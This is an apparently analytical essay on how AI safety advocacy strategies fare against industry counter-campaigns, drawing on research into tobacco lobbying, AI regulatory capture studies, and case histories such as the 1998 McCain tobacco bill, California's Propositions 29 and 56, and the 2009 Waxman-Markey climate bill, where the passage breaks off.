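# Stress-testing AI safety advocacy strategies against adversarial counter-campaigns

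## What a counter-campaign is and what it means for a strategy to survive one

AI restraint means any policy that limits how companies build or release advanced AI. The mildest kind is a disclosure law, which requires developers to publish their safety plans or report serious incidents. Mandatory testing goes further. Examiners check a system for dangerous abilities, and under the stricter proposals the developer may not release it until it passes. A pause would temporarily stop work on more powerful systems. A ban would forbid one kind of system outright, usually superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything.

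Advocates of these policies work in four ways. They lobby legislators, officials and their staff in private. They try to persuade the public through advertising, interviews and open letters. They draft bills and look for sponsors. And they back election candidates who favour restraint.

A counter-campaign is an organised effort to defeat, weaken or reverse what an advocacy campaign seeks. Many AI companies, investors and trade associations oppose the policies that AI safety advocates seek, as do some researchers and politicians. Advocates can lose to a counter-campaign even with good polling, a willing sponsor and a sound bill, so a stress test checks, before or after the campaign, whether a strategy still works when a capable opponent responds to it. Election campaigns often do this in advance with a red team, people who attack their own side's plan as the opponent would.

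### Three opposing moves

To see how opponents work, suppose a state legislator proposes a bill requiring any company that trains a very large AI model to let outside experts test it before release, and two-thirds of voters support the bill.

Opponents can reframe the issue by replacing the advocates' frame, the aspect of the issue their message makes central, with one that favours their own side. Here, opponents run an advertisement in which the owner of a small software firm says the bill will send local jobs to China. The advertisement shifts voters' attention from safety to jobs without disputing that testing is sensible.

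They can also court a person who can pass, rewrite or stop a measure alone. In the invented state, that person is the governor. The opponents arrange dinners with investors, a letter from scientists the governor admires, and a draft veto message, rather than trying to persuade voters.

Opponents can also use the decision maker's personal incentives, such as donations, ambition, fear of being targeted, and future jobs. For example, a governor might hope to run for president, and a large donor lets it be known that money will go to candidates friendly to AI. Or the bill's committee chair might be retiring and hear that a trade association is hiring. Nobody has to mention the bill, and neither official has to believe the opponents' argument.

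Real counter-campaigns combine these moves, and they also sue, fund research and set up front groups (organisations that present themselves as independent but speak for undisclosed or little-known backers). The three moves condense longer lists that researchers have compiled from corporate lobbying, especially by the tobacco industry.

### The Policy Dystopia Model

Lawsuits in the United States forced tobacco companies to disclose internal documents. The archive now holds more than 14 million of them, and scholars have published over 800 studies based on it. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) synthesizes part of that research, using 65 papers from two earlier systematic reviews, 45 on tobacco taxes and 20 on marketing rules. Ulucanlar marked each smallest meaningful idea in the papers as either an argument or a technique, and the team grouped the marked ideas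 into categories. The model therefore draws on the documents only through other scholars' findings.

The tobacco companies' arguments were versions of one story, in which the proposed policy would fail and do wide damage, hence the term "dystopia". They said it would destroy jobs, shrink tax revenue, increase smuggling, break trade law and punish the poor, and that its health benefits were unproven or imaginary. The companies seldom dwelt on their own lost profits, and they had different people make different arguments. An economist talked about jobs, a police officer about smuggling and a worried citizen about the nanny state. In a 1989 document, Philip Morris planned to speak at times as itself, at times as independent scientists and at times as "the smoker".

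The actions carried that story to the people who mattered. Companies managed coalitions and information, involved themselves directly in policy-making, went to court, and in some cases took part in the smuggling they warned about. Ulucanlar and colleagues identified more than 50 alliances with groups that had no commercial tie to tobacco, such as trade unions and women's organisations, and at least 15 bodies built to look like spontaneous citizens' movements. Arguments and actions reinforced each other, because a story about unfair taxes gave a union a reason to join, and the union's support made the story easier to believe.

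Reframing comes from the argument half of the model. Courting decision makers corresponds to what the researchers call access, for which they cite 36 papers. In Uzbekistan and Western Australia, health ministers had begun work on advertising bans or pack warnings when the industry appealed to more senior politicians, and the prime minister or deputy prime minister told the ministers to back down. Personal incentives correspond to "incentives and threats", a category that has 14 papers and covers campaign money, travel, entertainment, and threats to withdraw investment. The difference in paper counts is weak evidence about which move matters more, because an offer or a threat probably leaves less of a record than a meeting.

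The model has limits when applied to AI. Most of the papers concern rich countries, and some describe events of the 1970s. The team started by rejecting an older view of lobbying as an honest exchange of information between business and government, so they were not looking for cases where the industry's arguments were valid. A collection of papers about industry interference also cannot show how often any tactic succeeds.

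*Corporate Political Activity* (Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues, 2023) drew on 35 studies to build a version that also covers alcohol, gambling and ultra-processed food. The strategies were much alike across the four industries, with one exception on road safety. There, alcohol companies supported measures that would hardly affect sales, such as education campaigns, instead of predicting disaster. A partial concession like this removes the pressure for a stronger measure, and advocates who have prepared only for a scare campaign will not expect it.

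### Similar tactics in AI policy

Researchers who study AI lobbying have no archive as large as the one on the tobacco industry, so they work from interviews and the press. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, some of them in Europe. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI models. They studied regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so lobbying that leads to a good law does not count.

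The interviewers showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered in AI policy. Agenda-setting, which includes reframing, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Thirteen experts named advocacy, which includes lobbying, private meetings and dinners; ten named influence over academia; and only four named donations and gifts. The most common frames were the race with China and a supposed choice between safety and innovation. A former congressional staffer described a subtler one. The staffer said companies like to fight over technical details, and that arguing with them there is like arguing with the military over its own statistics.

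There were also signs of the personal-incentive move. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its view of technology and oppose those who did not. One expert reported that many elected officials read this as hostility to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Another expert recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had taken a policy job at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

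Even so, most of the interviewees did not think US policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against saying that it has. Their sample was small and not random, and showing people a list of channels may have prompted some answers. The timing of the interviews matters most for the low count on donations. One expert said money was not yet dominant but soon would be, and super PACs, US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, have since entered AI politics.

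*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and reports a search for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles were drawn at random from a pool the researchers had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between late 2023 and early 2025, each around an international AI summit. The search found 249 instances. Mechanisms that shape public debate or knowledge were among the most frequent, and 49 of the articles contained a narrative that justified industry's position. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 articles, complaints about red tape in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12. In eight articles, the competitiveness narrative appeared alongside a government repeating industry's framing as its own, which means the reframing had already worked.

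These counts are uncertain. Two people read each article independently, and before discussing their differences they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35. The result also depends heavily on who picked the articles, since lobbying appears in 40% of the hand-collected set and 3% of the Reuters set. Many of the instances are not counter-campaigning in the sense used here. For example, a company that ignores copyright law is breaking a rule, not organising against a new one. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that any mechanism caused any policy outcome. Together with the interviews, their study supports the modest conclusion that the tobacco industry's kinds of argument and access are present in AI policy and that framing is the part outsiders see most.

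Opponents of AI rules often say that governments should wait for better evidence of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares this argument with earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. It presents three unlabelled quotations that are hard to tell apart: one from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against a Californian AI bill. It also reports that five of the seventeen people who signed a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry positions that the article did not disclose.

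This is an essay with chosen examples, so it could not show how often the demand for evidence is a pretext. Similar wording does not prove similar motives. Casper and colleagues themselves say that the people calling for evidence are a diverse group, and some of those they quote are academics who have long criticised AI companies' claims.

When a US agency plans a rule, it must usually invite written comments from the public, and a well-staffed company could in theory overwhelm the agency with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that public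 comments alone are an unlikely route to regulatory capture. Their data don't cover private meetings.

### Four measures of survival

People who disagree about whether a campaign won are often looking at different things. Four measures keep these apart.

Public support is the share of people who still favour the policy after hearing both the advocates' and the opponents' arguments. Salience, which is how much the issue matters to voters compared with other issues, also has to be considered, because a governor can safely veto a bill that 70% of people favour if it decides almost nobody's vote.

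We can judge how well the text of a measure survived by comparing what the law finally requires with what the advocates first proposed. Tobacco research provides a scale for this comparison. Ulucanlar and colleagues found that companies tried first to defeat a measure, and settled for delaying or weakening it if they could not. They also tried to prevent later action, for instance through preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. After a law passed, they worked to overturn it or find ways around it, so a signed bill is only early evidence that a strategy has survived. Canada's large pack warnings came 11 months late in the 1990s after the companies invoked trade agreements, and Malaysia's first comprehensive tobacco law passed in weakened form. *Looking back and planning ahead* uses the Policy Dystopia Model to trace how New Zealand enacted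 measures meant to bring smoking close to an end, and how its government then repealed them.

The coalition measure is whether the groups that began the campaign together still want the same thing. Tobacco companies targeted coalitions directly. They supported campaigns against domestic violence to keep women's organisations neutral on smoking, and promoted decoy bills to make health groups divide their efforts. In South Carolina, a policy organisation allied with the industry got health groups to pledge not to seek tax rises. Smith and McDaniel (2016), in a commentary on *The Policy Dystopia Model*, advise health advocates to give alliances, arguments and policy levers as much attention as the industry does.

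The final goal is to lower the chance of the harm that the advocates fear. It is the hardest to judge, and it can fail while the other three hold. In a September 2025 forum post, *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a writer who tracks AI companies' lobbying called two state measures on AI safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, too weak to matter much, but deferred to experts who thought both would do substantial good. If close observers on the advocates' side are this unsure, the passage of a bill is weak evidence that the final goal has been met.

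### Attacks that find a real flaw

Some attacks only move opinion, while others expose a flaw in the proposal, and the two call for different responses. A rough test is whether the objection would trouble someone who shares the advocates' aim. If the invented testing bill sets its size threshold so low that it covers a university laboratory, a supporter of testing would want to know, and the remedy is an amendment. The advertisement about jobs going to China gives that supporter nothing to fix, so the response to it is a rebuttal or a better framing of the bill.

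Attackers' motives are a poor guide to whether they have found a real flaw in a strategy. An internal British American Tobacco document recommended using certain trade-law arguments to lobby governments even where they were "not conclusive", which looks like an attempt only to sway opinion. The industry's warning that high taxes encourage smuggling is harder to classify. Taxes do make smuggling profitable, but the industry also made the problem worse. R.J. Reynolds sponsored an anti-smuggling front group while owning a company that kept its smuggling networks in Canada running. The industry then used the smuggling problem to get a tax rise reversed.

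The demand for evidence splits in the same way for AI. Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it and mostly require documentation and reporting. They argue that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 the United States had one of the 15 fully in place, a government AI institute. On this reasoning, advocates of a disclosure law can dismiss the objection that evidence is lacking, while advocates of a pause or a ban have to answer it on the merits.

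The opponents' most serious objection is that the regulator may, over time, come to serve the industry it covers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes this theory from the economist George Stigler and rates AI as especially exposed because the technology moves quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that this can happen without corruption, and that AI also threatens the incomes of established groups such as lawyers, the media and the healthcare industry, which would complicate a central regulator's position. If the objection is right, advocates could achieve their final goal, a testing agency, and find that it protects the largest developers. The problem is partly fixable, and Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government, independent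 funding, and stricter rules on officials who leave for industry jobs.

Advocates run counter-campaigns too. When companies ask Congress to override state AI laws, supporters of those laws organise to defeat the proposal, using the same tactics. Birhane and colleagues, who want stronger regulation, recommend that critics of the industry use protests, lawsuits, lobbying, economic pressure and new narratives. The review *Framing health taxes* likewise treats framing as a way both to advance such taxes and to thwart them. Both sides can also use the charge of "regulatory capture". Birhane and colleagues make it against companies that want fewer rules, and Wei and colleagues note that some corporate figures have made the same charge in ways that seem to serve their own interests.

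## Tobacco: the 1998 Senate bill and California's cigarette tax votes

In January 1954, soon after researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, the main American cigarette companies ran an advertisement in newspapers across the country titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It told smokers that the question was unsettled and promised that the companies would pay for research into it. The companies set up a Tobacco Industry Research Committee the same year. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* credits the plan to John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, who convinced the chief executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. Grants to sceptical scientists kept the link between smoking and cancer looking disputed, and fossil fuel companies later copied the method.

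By the late 1990s, few people outside the industry still doubted the link between smoking and disease. In the fights described below, the tobacco companies argued mainly about taxes, bureaucracy and who would get the money, and said little about health.

### The McCain bill

In June 1997 the tobacco companies reached a deal with 40 states, whose attorneys general wanted to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies would pay about $368 billion over 25 years and curb their advertising in return for immunity from most lawsuits. The deal needed an act of Congress. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, asked John McCain, chairman of the Commerce Committee, to produce a bill, and the committee approved his bill 19 to 1.

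The Senate bill was much harsher than the deal the companies had accepted. Time's *Up in Smoke* reports that it would have raised at least $516 billion over 25 years and penalised the companies if teenage smoking did not fall. Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* lists the other main terms: a cigarette tax of $1.10 a pack, more power over tobacco for the Food and Drug Administration, compulsory limits on advertising, and a cap of $8 billion a year on lawsuit payments in place of immunity. The companies had agreed to pay in exchange for legal protection, but the bill raised the price and removed most of the protection. They said it would bankrupt them, walked away from the talks and began advertising against it.

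The tobacco industry's advertisements presented the bill as a huge tax increase that would feed big government. Most accounts put their cost at about $40 million. The Christian Science Monitor says $50 million, five times the cost of the 1993 "Harry and Louise" advertisements against President Clinton's health plan. On the Senate floor, McCain said he had heard a figure of $100 million (Congressional Record, 1998). Some of the advertisements carried the name of the National Smokers Alliance, which the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, called a front for the industry. Health groups paid for advertisements too, but CancerNetwork's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote* says the industry's effort overwhelmed theirs. McCain said he heard callers to talk shows parroting the industry's lines.

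On 9 June, at the weekly lunch of Republican senators, conservatives handed out a new survey by the Republican pollster Linda DiVall, in which voters rejected the bill by 57% to 34%. The tobacco industry had paid for part of the survey, and Time reports that the wording of the questions made the bill look bad. Democratic pollsters replied that more than two-thirds of voters still wanted some tobacco bill. Both findings could be right, because voters can want action on smoking and still dislike a particular bill after hearing that it is a tax.

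Lott was the key decision maker. The tobacco companies were by far the largest donors of "soft money" (gifts to parties rather than candidates) to the Republicans, and Lott had feared that voters would punish the party for protecting them. Mitch McConnell, who ran the Senate Republicans' campaign committee, told Lott in June that the danger had passed. McConnell said that his candidates were safe, that defending tobacco would help more than hurt in Kentucky and North Carolina, and that the industry was promising advertisements to defend senators accused of killing the bill. The account of this promise comes from press reports of private conversations, but McConnell did not disown it. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco-Free Kids Files FEC Complaint Against The Tobacco Industry* (1998), which argues that the offer was an illegal corporate contribution, quotes him telling the Wall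 Street Journal that such advertisements would generally help the people who had decided to kill the bill.

On 17 June, 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 that Senate rules require, and 42 voted against. California Healthline's *Parliamentary Move Finally Kills Senate Bill* reports that the only Democrats to vote no came from Kentucky and Virginia, both tobacco states, and that a second vote on a budget rule then sent the bill back to committee. Most senators wanted to go ahead with the bill, but the industry could block it without the support of a majority of the public or the Senate. It needed only 41 senators who felt safe voting no, and the advertisements, the poll and the promise of more advertisements all helped them feel safe.

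Supporters had also made concessions that did not save the bill. Lott told them it would have a better chance if they accepted an income tax cut for married couples and new money to fight drugs. They accepted both, although health groups complained that the amendments took money away from preventing teenage smoking. The amendments then made it easier for opponents to mock the bill as a bloated monument to big government. In the last private meeting, McCain protested that it had become a Republican bill, but his colleagues killed it.

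Some explanations of the defeat point to causes other than the industry. Michael Moore, the Mississippi attorney general who had filed the first of the state lawsuits, blamed partisan politics and overreaching "by everybody". Clinton was distracted by a scandal. He had also budgeted $65.5 billion of tobacco revenue for education and health programmes, which gave the tax-and-spend charge some truth. Time concluded that the advertisements could not have worked alone, and that Republicans had calculated that a contented public would not punish them for killing the bill. On that account, the bill lacked urgency for voters more than it lacked their support. When McCain ran for president in 2000, the National Smokers Alliance, which was on the industry's side, planned to spend about $25,000 on advertisements in Virginia attacking him over the bill, after a similar campaign in South Carolina, according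 to California Healthline's *Smokers Alliance Plans Attack Ads in Va*.

### Proposition 29

Voters in California can pass laws themselves, without going through legislators like Lott and McConnell. Proposition 29, on the ballot in June 2012, would have added $1 to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and raised about $735 million a year, mostly for research on cancer and other diseases that smoking causes. In March, 67% of likely voters supported it. By late May, after weeks of advertising, 53% did, according to the Public Policy Institute of California's *Drop in Support for Cigarette Tax, Most Back Term Limits Change* (2012). It lost by 24,076 votes out of more than 5.1 million, or 0.4 percentage points.

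The fullest account, *Tobacco Control in California, 2007-2014* (Cox, Barry and colleagues, 2014), found that the industry and its allies spent $47.7 million against the measure and health groups spent $8.4 million for it, although newspapers reported that supporters had raised about $12 million.

In the Public Policy Institute of California's surveys, support for raising cigarette taxes in general was 63% in both March and May. The opposition "never argued against cigarette taxes," the political scientist Dan Schnur said in the Los Angeles Times' *Supporters admit defeat on Prop. 29 tobacco tax* (2012). In its first advertisement, which started on 16 April, a doctor in a white coat said that she opposed smoking and had liked the idea of Prop. 29 until she read the fine print. She said that none of the money would go to new cancer treatment and that some of it could leave the state. In other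 advertisements, the campaign complained of a new bureaucracy, run by political appointees, that could spend $125 million a year on salaries, overheads and buildings.

The institute's president took the 14-point drop as proof of what a well-funded opposition can do. A columnist at NBC Los Angeles called that a mistake. The poll cannot show who is right, because it does not distinguish voters who learned what the measure contained from voters misled by advertisements.

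Some of the objections had substance. The measure did not require the research money to stay in California, which one more line could have fixed. Don Perata, a former state senator, had filed the first version before the big health charities knew about it. That version gave no money to tobacco control, so the charities had to negotiate a rewrite. Perata then filed a third version, after the commissions that spend an earlier tobacco tax on young children's programmes protested that the measure would not make up the revenue they stood to lose. Even people who disliked the tobacco companies had reasons to vote no. The Daily Beast's *California’s Proposition 29 Is Yet Another Ballot Initiative* (2012) objects that the measure kept the revenue out of the general budget and beyond legislators' control while the state was cutting services. Perata answered that the industry would have fought the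 tax even if all the money had gone to the general fund. He was probably right about the industry, but his answer did not address the concern of voters who shared the objection.

Supporters also ran a poor campaign. Their first television advertisement appeared on 8 May, three weeks after the opposition's and on the day postal voting opened, and 65% of voters voted by post. The American Cancer Society's national office gave more than $5 million from the middle of May, which was too late to do more than buy extra airtime for existing advertisements. Those advertisements showed doctors and cancer survivors saying that the tax would save lives, but did not answer the claim that the money would leave California. A study by Stanton Glantz, one of Cox's co-authors, had estimated that the measure would add about 12,000 jobs in the state.

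Cox and colleagues think the supporters should have attacked the industry instead. An online parody of the tobacco companies drew 250,000 views, while a survivor's story drew 700. This is weak evidence, because the counts include views after the vote, up to 2014, and many viewers may not have been voters. Two advertising executives told Cox and colleagues the same thing, but both had made California's earlier anti-industry advertisements. When supporters did attack, they partly succeeded. They publicised that the doctor, La Donna Porter, had appeared in the industry's advertisements against another cigarette tax in 2006 and had argued against regulating a rocket-fuel chemical at the suggestion of a lobbyist for its users. The opposition withdrew her television advertisement on 9 May, but by then it had launched another, in which a man in a laboratory made much the same case.

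The choice of messengers followed an old plan. In June 1977, the year before Californians voted on restricting smoking in public places, a poll for the tobacco companies' lobbying organisation showed that the public thought badly of the industry. The organisation's consultants recommended that the companies stay out of sight, set up a citizens' committee to speak for the campaign, and control it through a secret steering group. The 1978 measure started three to one ahead and lost in all 58 counties. In 2012 Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds never commented on Proposition 29 in the media, and business and taxpayer groups spoke in their place. Most of the organisations in the opposing coalition had financial or other ties to the industry.

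### Proposition 56 and why it won

Supporters tried again in November 2016 with a bigger tax, $2 a pack. Most of the money would go to Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people on low incomes. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 56, Tobacco Tax Increase (2016)* reports that opponents raised $71 million, almost all of it from cigarette companies. They called the measure a grab by "wealthy special interests", said it would take at least $600 million a year from schools, and complained that only 13% of the revenue would go to treating smokers or stopping children from starting. A Los Angeles Times column, *The tobacco industry’s deceitful Prop 56 campaign* (2016), also noted that the industry was virtually the campaign's only backer.

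This time support held. Wikipedia's *2016 California Proposition 56* records 59% in favour in a September poll and 64.4% on election day.

One possible explanation is how the revenue would be spent. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Tobacco Company Cash Crushes Tax Increases* (2017) cites Josh Altic, who tracks ballot measures at Ballotpedia, as saying that voters have become more likely to consider a tax's size and how its revenue will be used. Health insurance may be more popular than a research fund. But a third California measure, Proposition 86, lost narrowly in 2006 even though it too would have sent most of its revenue to health care, in its case hospitals, and about 11% to tobacco control.

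Turnout is another explanation. About 13.9 million people voted on Proposition 56, in a presidential election, against 5.1 million in the 2012 primary. A larger electorate usually includes more young and poor voters, though some of them smoke. KFF Health News' *California Voters Pass $2 Cigarette Tax* (2016) reports that Colorado, Missouri and North Dakota rejected cigarette taxes the same day, so high turnout cannot be enough by itself.

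The coalition was also broader and much richer. Hospitals gave $10 million by mid-September, unions, doctors and dentists gave millions more, and the investor Tom Steyer eventually gave over $11 million. The Yes side raised $35.5 million, so although the industry spent more than in 2012, its advantage shrank from about 5-to-1 to 2-to-1. In *California Voters Approve $2 Tobacco…*, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids credits a robust campaign to counter the industry's advertisements, something Proposition 29 had lacked.

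Because all of these changed at once, we cannot tell from two votes which one mattered. Any one change could have supplied the 24,076 votes that Proposition 29 needed, but a 29-point lead probably took several. Money is the most plausible common element, since it pays for early advertising and rebuttals, which the 2012 campaign lacked.

The tax seems to have helped smokers quit. *Association of a major tobacco tax increase in California* reports that the share of smokers who quit rose from 11.5% in 2014-2016 to 14.2% in 2017-2019, while the share in other states that raised their taxes did not change significantly. California had also nearly quadrupled its spending on prevention, so the price rise does not explain all of the difference.

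### Preemption of local smoking rules

Tobacco companies had more success with state legislatures than with local governments. Between 2007 and 2014, Californian legislators introduced 17 bills to close gaps in the state's smoke-free law. Three became law, and Cox and colleagues say they had little practical effect. By August 2014, 31 of the state's cities and counties had added e-cigarettes to their smoking bans. In Los Angeles, the industry hired major lobbyists and bought advertising against proposed e-cigarette rules, but the city council passed strong ones. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to local politicians being more sensitive to public support for health measures and less dependent on industry money.

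Preemption removes that advantage. Usually, the legislature passes a weak statewide smoking law with a clause that forbids cities to go further. That one law cancels dozens of stronger local ones, and the companies have to watch one legislature instead of hundreds of city councils. The weak law is also a partial concession that lets legislators who vote for it say they have acted on smoking.

The pattern is older than local smoking bans. *Compromise or Capitulation?* describes the first federal law on cigarette labels, which Congress passed in 1965. The companies accepted the warning that health advocates wanted on every pack, and in exchange the law barred states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising. The warnings later helped the companies argue in court that smokers had known the risks. Opponents of state AI laws are now also asking Congress to preempt those laws.

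Advocates responded by taking bills to health and environment committees, which were less beholden to the industry than agricultural committees, according to Faunalytics' *Learning From The Anti-Smoking Movement To Help Animals*. They also used ballot measures to get around legislatures, and kept passing local rules so that any preemption bill would have to override protections people already had. *Tobacco War*, a history of the Californian campaign, traces hundreds of local ordinances to a small group of activists in the early 1970s. When Philip Morris backed a ballot measure in 1994 to replace California's local rules with weaker statewide ones, voters rejected it by more than two to one.

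The tobacco industry still uses this approach. The Center for Public Integrity's *How Big Tobacco lobbies to safeguard e-cigarettes* found that the industry had gotten wording into the laws of at least 19 states that makes e-cigarettes harder to tax and regulate under existing smoking rules.

### Contributions and votes

Three weeks after the McCain bill failed, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids published a scorecard. *Strong Link Shown Between Senate Votes Against Tobacco Bill* (1998) reports that senators who mostly voted with the tobacco industry had taken an average of $34,083 from tobacco interests since 1987, compared with $8,108 for those who mostly voted against it.

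The gap doesn't show that the money changed any votes. The companies had good reason to give to senators who already agreed with them, and Republicans, tobacco-state senators and opponents of taxes would have voted against the bill even without contributions.

Luke and Krauss (2004), in *Where there's smoke there's money*, tried to separate these influences. They collected the votes of 527 members of Congress on 49 tobacco-related bills between 1997 and 2000, and added up what each member had received from the industry's political action committees (the bodies through which US companies may give to candidates) from 1993 to 2000. Party mattered most, with Republicans voting the industry's way 73% of the time and Democrats 23%. After adjusting for party, home state and the amount of tobacco farming there, they found that members who received more money voted with the industry more often. Each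 $10,000 was associated with a 9.8% higher likelihood of a pro-tobacco vote among Democrats and a 3.5% higher likelihood among Republicans.

Wright (2004), in *Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting on Tobacco Policy, 1980–2000*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that members' general views on business and regulation explained the industry's success better than its contributions did. The contributions had only sporadic and limited effect on taxes and regulation, and a clear influence only on farm questions.

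The two studies differ partly in what they control for. Party is a crude measure of belief. A pro-business Democrat may attract tobacco money and vote against tobacco taxes for the same reason, and a model that controls only for party will attribute the vote to the money. That may be why Luke and Krauss found the stronger link among Democrats. Some of the contributions they counted also arrived after the votes and could have been rewards.

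Neither study measures the promise to run advertisements that McConnell described to his colleagues, because such a promise does not appear as a contribution in the committees' records. Roll calls also omit bills that a leader never brings to a vote and amendments that a chairman drops after a phone call. Money could therefore strongly influence the few people who control the agenda, even though the evidence that contributions buy votes is weak.

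### Lawsuits and the WHO treaty

The defences that lasted longest came from lawsuits, which did not depend on winning a vote. Starting with Mississippi in 1994, state governments sued the tobacco companies for what they had spent on treating sick smokers in general. This spared them from having to prove that cigarettes had harmed a particular smoker, a claim that the industry could defeat by blaming the smoker's choices. When the McCain bill failed, the states went back to the companies, and in November 1998 the four largest agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. Third Bit's *Taming Tobacco* notes that the companies also agreed to restrict marketing to minors and to disband the organisations they had used to manufacture doubt.

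The 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies achieved much less than McCain had wanted, and the states still had to defend it. The companies began withholding about 8% of their payments in 2006, and California did not recover its share, $376 million with interest, until 2013. The payments also shrink as Americans smoke less, which gives states an awkward financial interest in cigarette sales.

The documents that the states' lawsuits forced the companies to release did the industry more lasting damage. A federal court drew on them in 2006 when it ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law. The 1,682-page ruling identified 145 acts of racketeering (Rotman, Ballweg and Gray, 2022, *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts*). After 11 years of appeals, the companies had to start publishing corrective statements. The documents also let advocates quote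 the industry's plans and helped researchers work out its methods, as Ulucanlar and colleagues did for the Policy Dystopia Model. Despite this exposure, Rotman and colleagues say that the companies still use these methods in state capitals across the country.

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control seeks to limit the tobacco industry's private access to officials. The treaty came into force in 2005 and has more than 180 parties, though the United States has signed without ratifying. The article obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines that the parties adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet the industry only when strictly necessary, to do so openly, and to refuse its gifts and partnerships. Under a rule like this, a minister can turn down a dinner invitation without judging the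 host's motives.

Governments observe it unevenly, and the treaty sets no penalty for ignoring it. Nigeria was already a party to the treaty when its senators took up a tobacco control bill in 2009. According to *Influence of the WHO framework convention on tobacco control on tobacco legislation*, industry lobbying and quarrels between ministries delayed the law, and a president signed it only as he was leaving office. In Mexico, also a party, officials told researchers that industry representatives had sought meetings with newly elected lawmakers and offered them gifts, holidays and financial support to reject tobacco control. Mexico still strengthened its law. The people interviewed for *The Perfect Storm* credited the governing party's majority on the health committee and thought the law might not have advanced without it.

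## Climate: the Waxman-Markey bill and Washington State's carbon votes

A cigarette tax raises costs only for smokers, but a carbon price raises them for everyone who drives, heats a home or uses electricity. Many economists favour it anyway, because it makes fossil fuels more expensive and lets firms and households find the cheapest ways to use less. A government can set the price directly by taxing each ton of carbon dioxide, or it can use cap and trade, in which it limits total emissions, issues permits (allowances) up to that limit and lets companies trade them. American campaigners sought a cap-and-trade law from Congress in 2009. Between 2016 and 2024, Washington State's voters decided on carbon pricing three times and its legislators once.

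### The "energy tax" and the coal industry's letters

The American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, called Waxman-Markey after the two Democratic congressmen who wrote it, would have cut US emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. Companies would have needed an allowance for every ton they emitted. At first, the government would have given away 85% of the allowances and sold the other 15% to protect poorer families from higher energy costs, according to D'Angelo Gore's *Cap-and-Trade Cost Inflation* (2009), an article for FactCheck.org. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 on 26 June 2009. Supporters needed 60 votes in the Senate, as they had for the McCain bill, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote.

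Republicans called the plan a "national energy tax" that would cost each household as much as $3,100 a year. A 2007 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had estimated that allowances under a cap would be worth $366 billion in 2015, and Republicans divided that by 117 million households. The calculation assumes that households pay for all the allowances and get nothing back. John Reilly, who co-wrote the study, told the House Republican leader, John Boehner, that this was misleading. Reilly put the cost at $340, then raised it to about $800 two weeks later after finding an error of his own. Boehner replied that Democrats would spend the money instead of returning it. The American Energy Alliance, which opposed the bill, defended the Republicans' figure in *The $3,100 Question* (2009), arguing that businesses would pass the whole cost of their allowances on to households.

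The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office also expected firms to pass the cost on. In its June 2009 analysis of the bill, it estimated that cost at about $890 per household in 2020. But most of the money would come back to people through rebates, help with utility bills and returns on their investments. The net cost would be about $175 per household, and the poorest fifth would end up about $40 better off.

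So advocates could rebut the $3,100 figure, but the worry behind it was harder to dismiss. Someone who wanted climate action and also cared about poor families could reasonably ask whether future Congresses would keep paying the rebates. Barack Obama had himself said in 2008 that electricity prices would "necessarily skyrocket" under a cap. The rebuttal was also hard to deliver because it began with an explanation of allowances. In May 2009, only 24% of Americans polled by Rasmussen said they understood what "cap and trade" meant, as the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol notes in *Naming the Problem* (2013).

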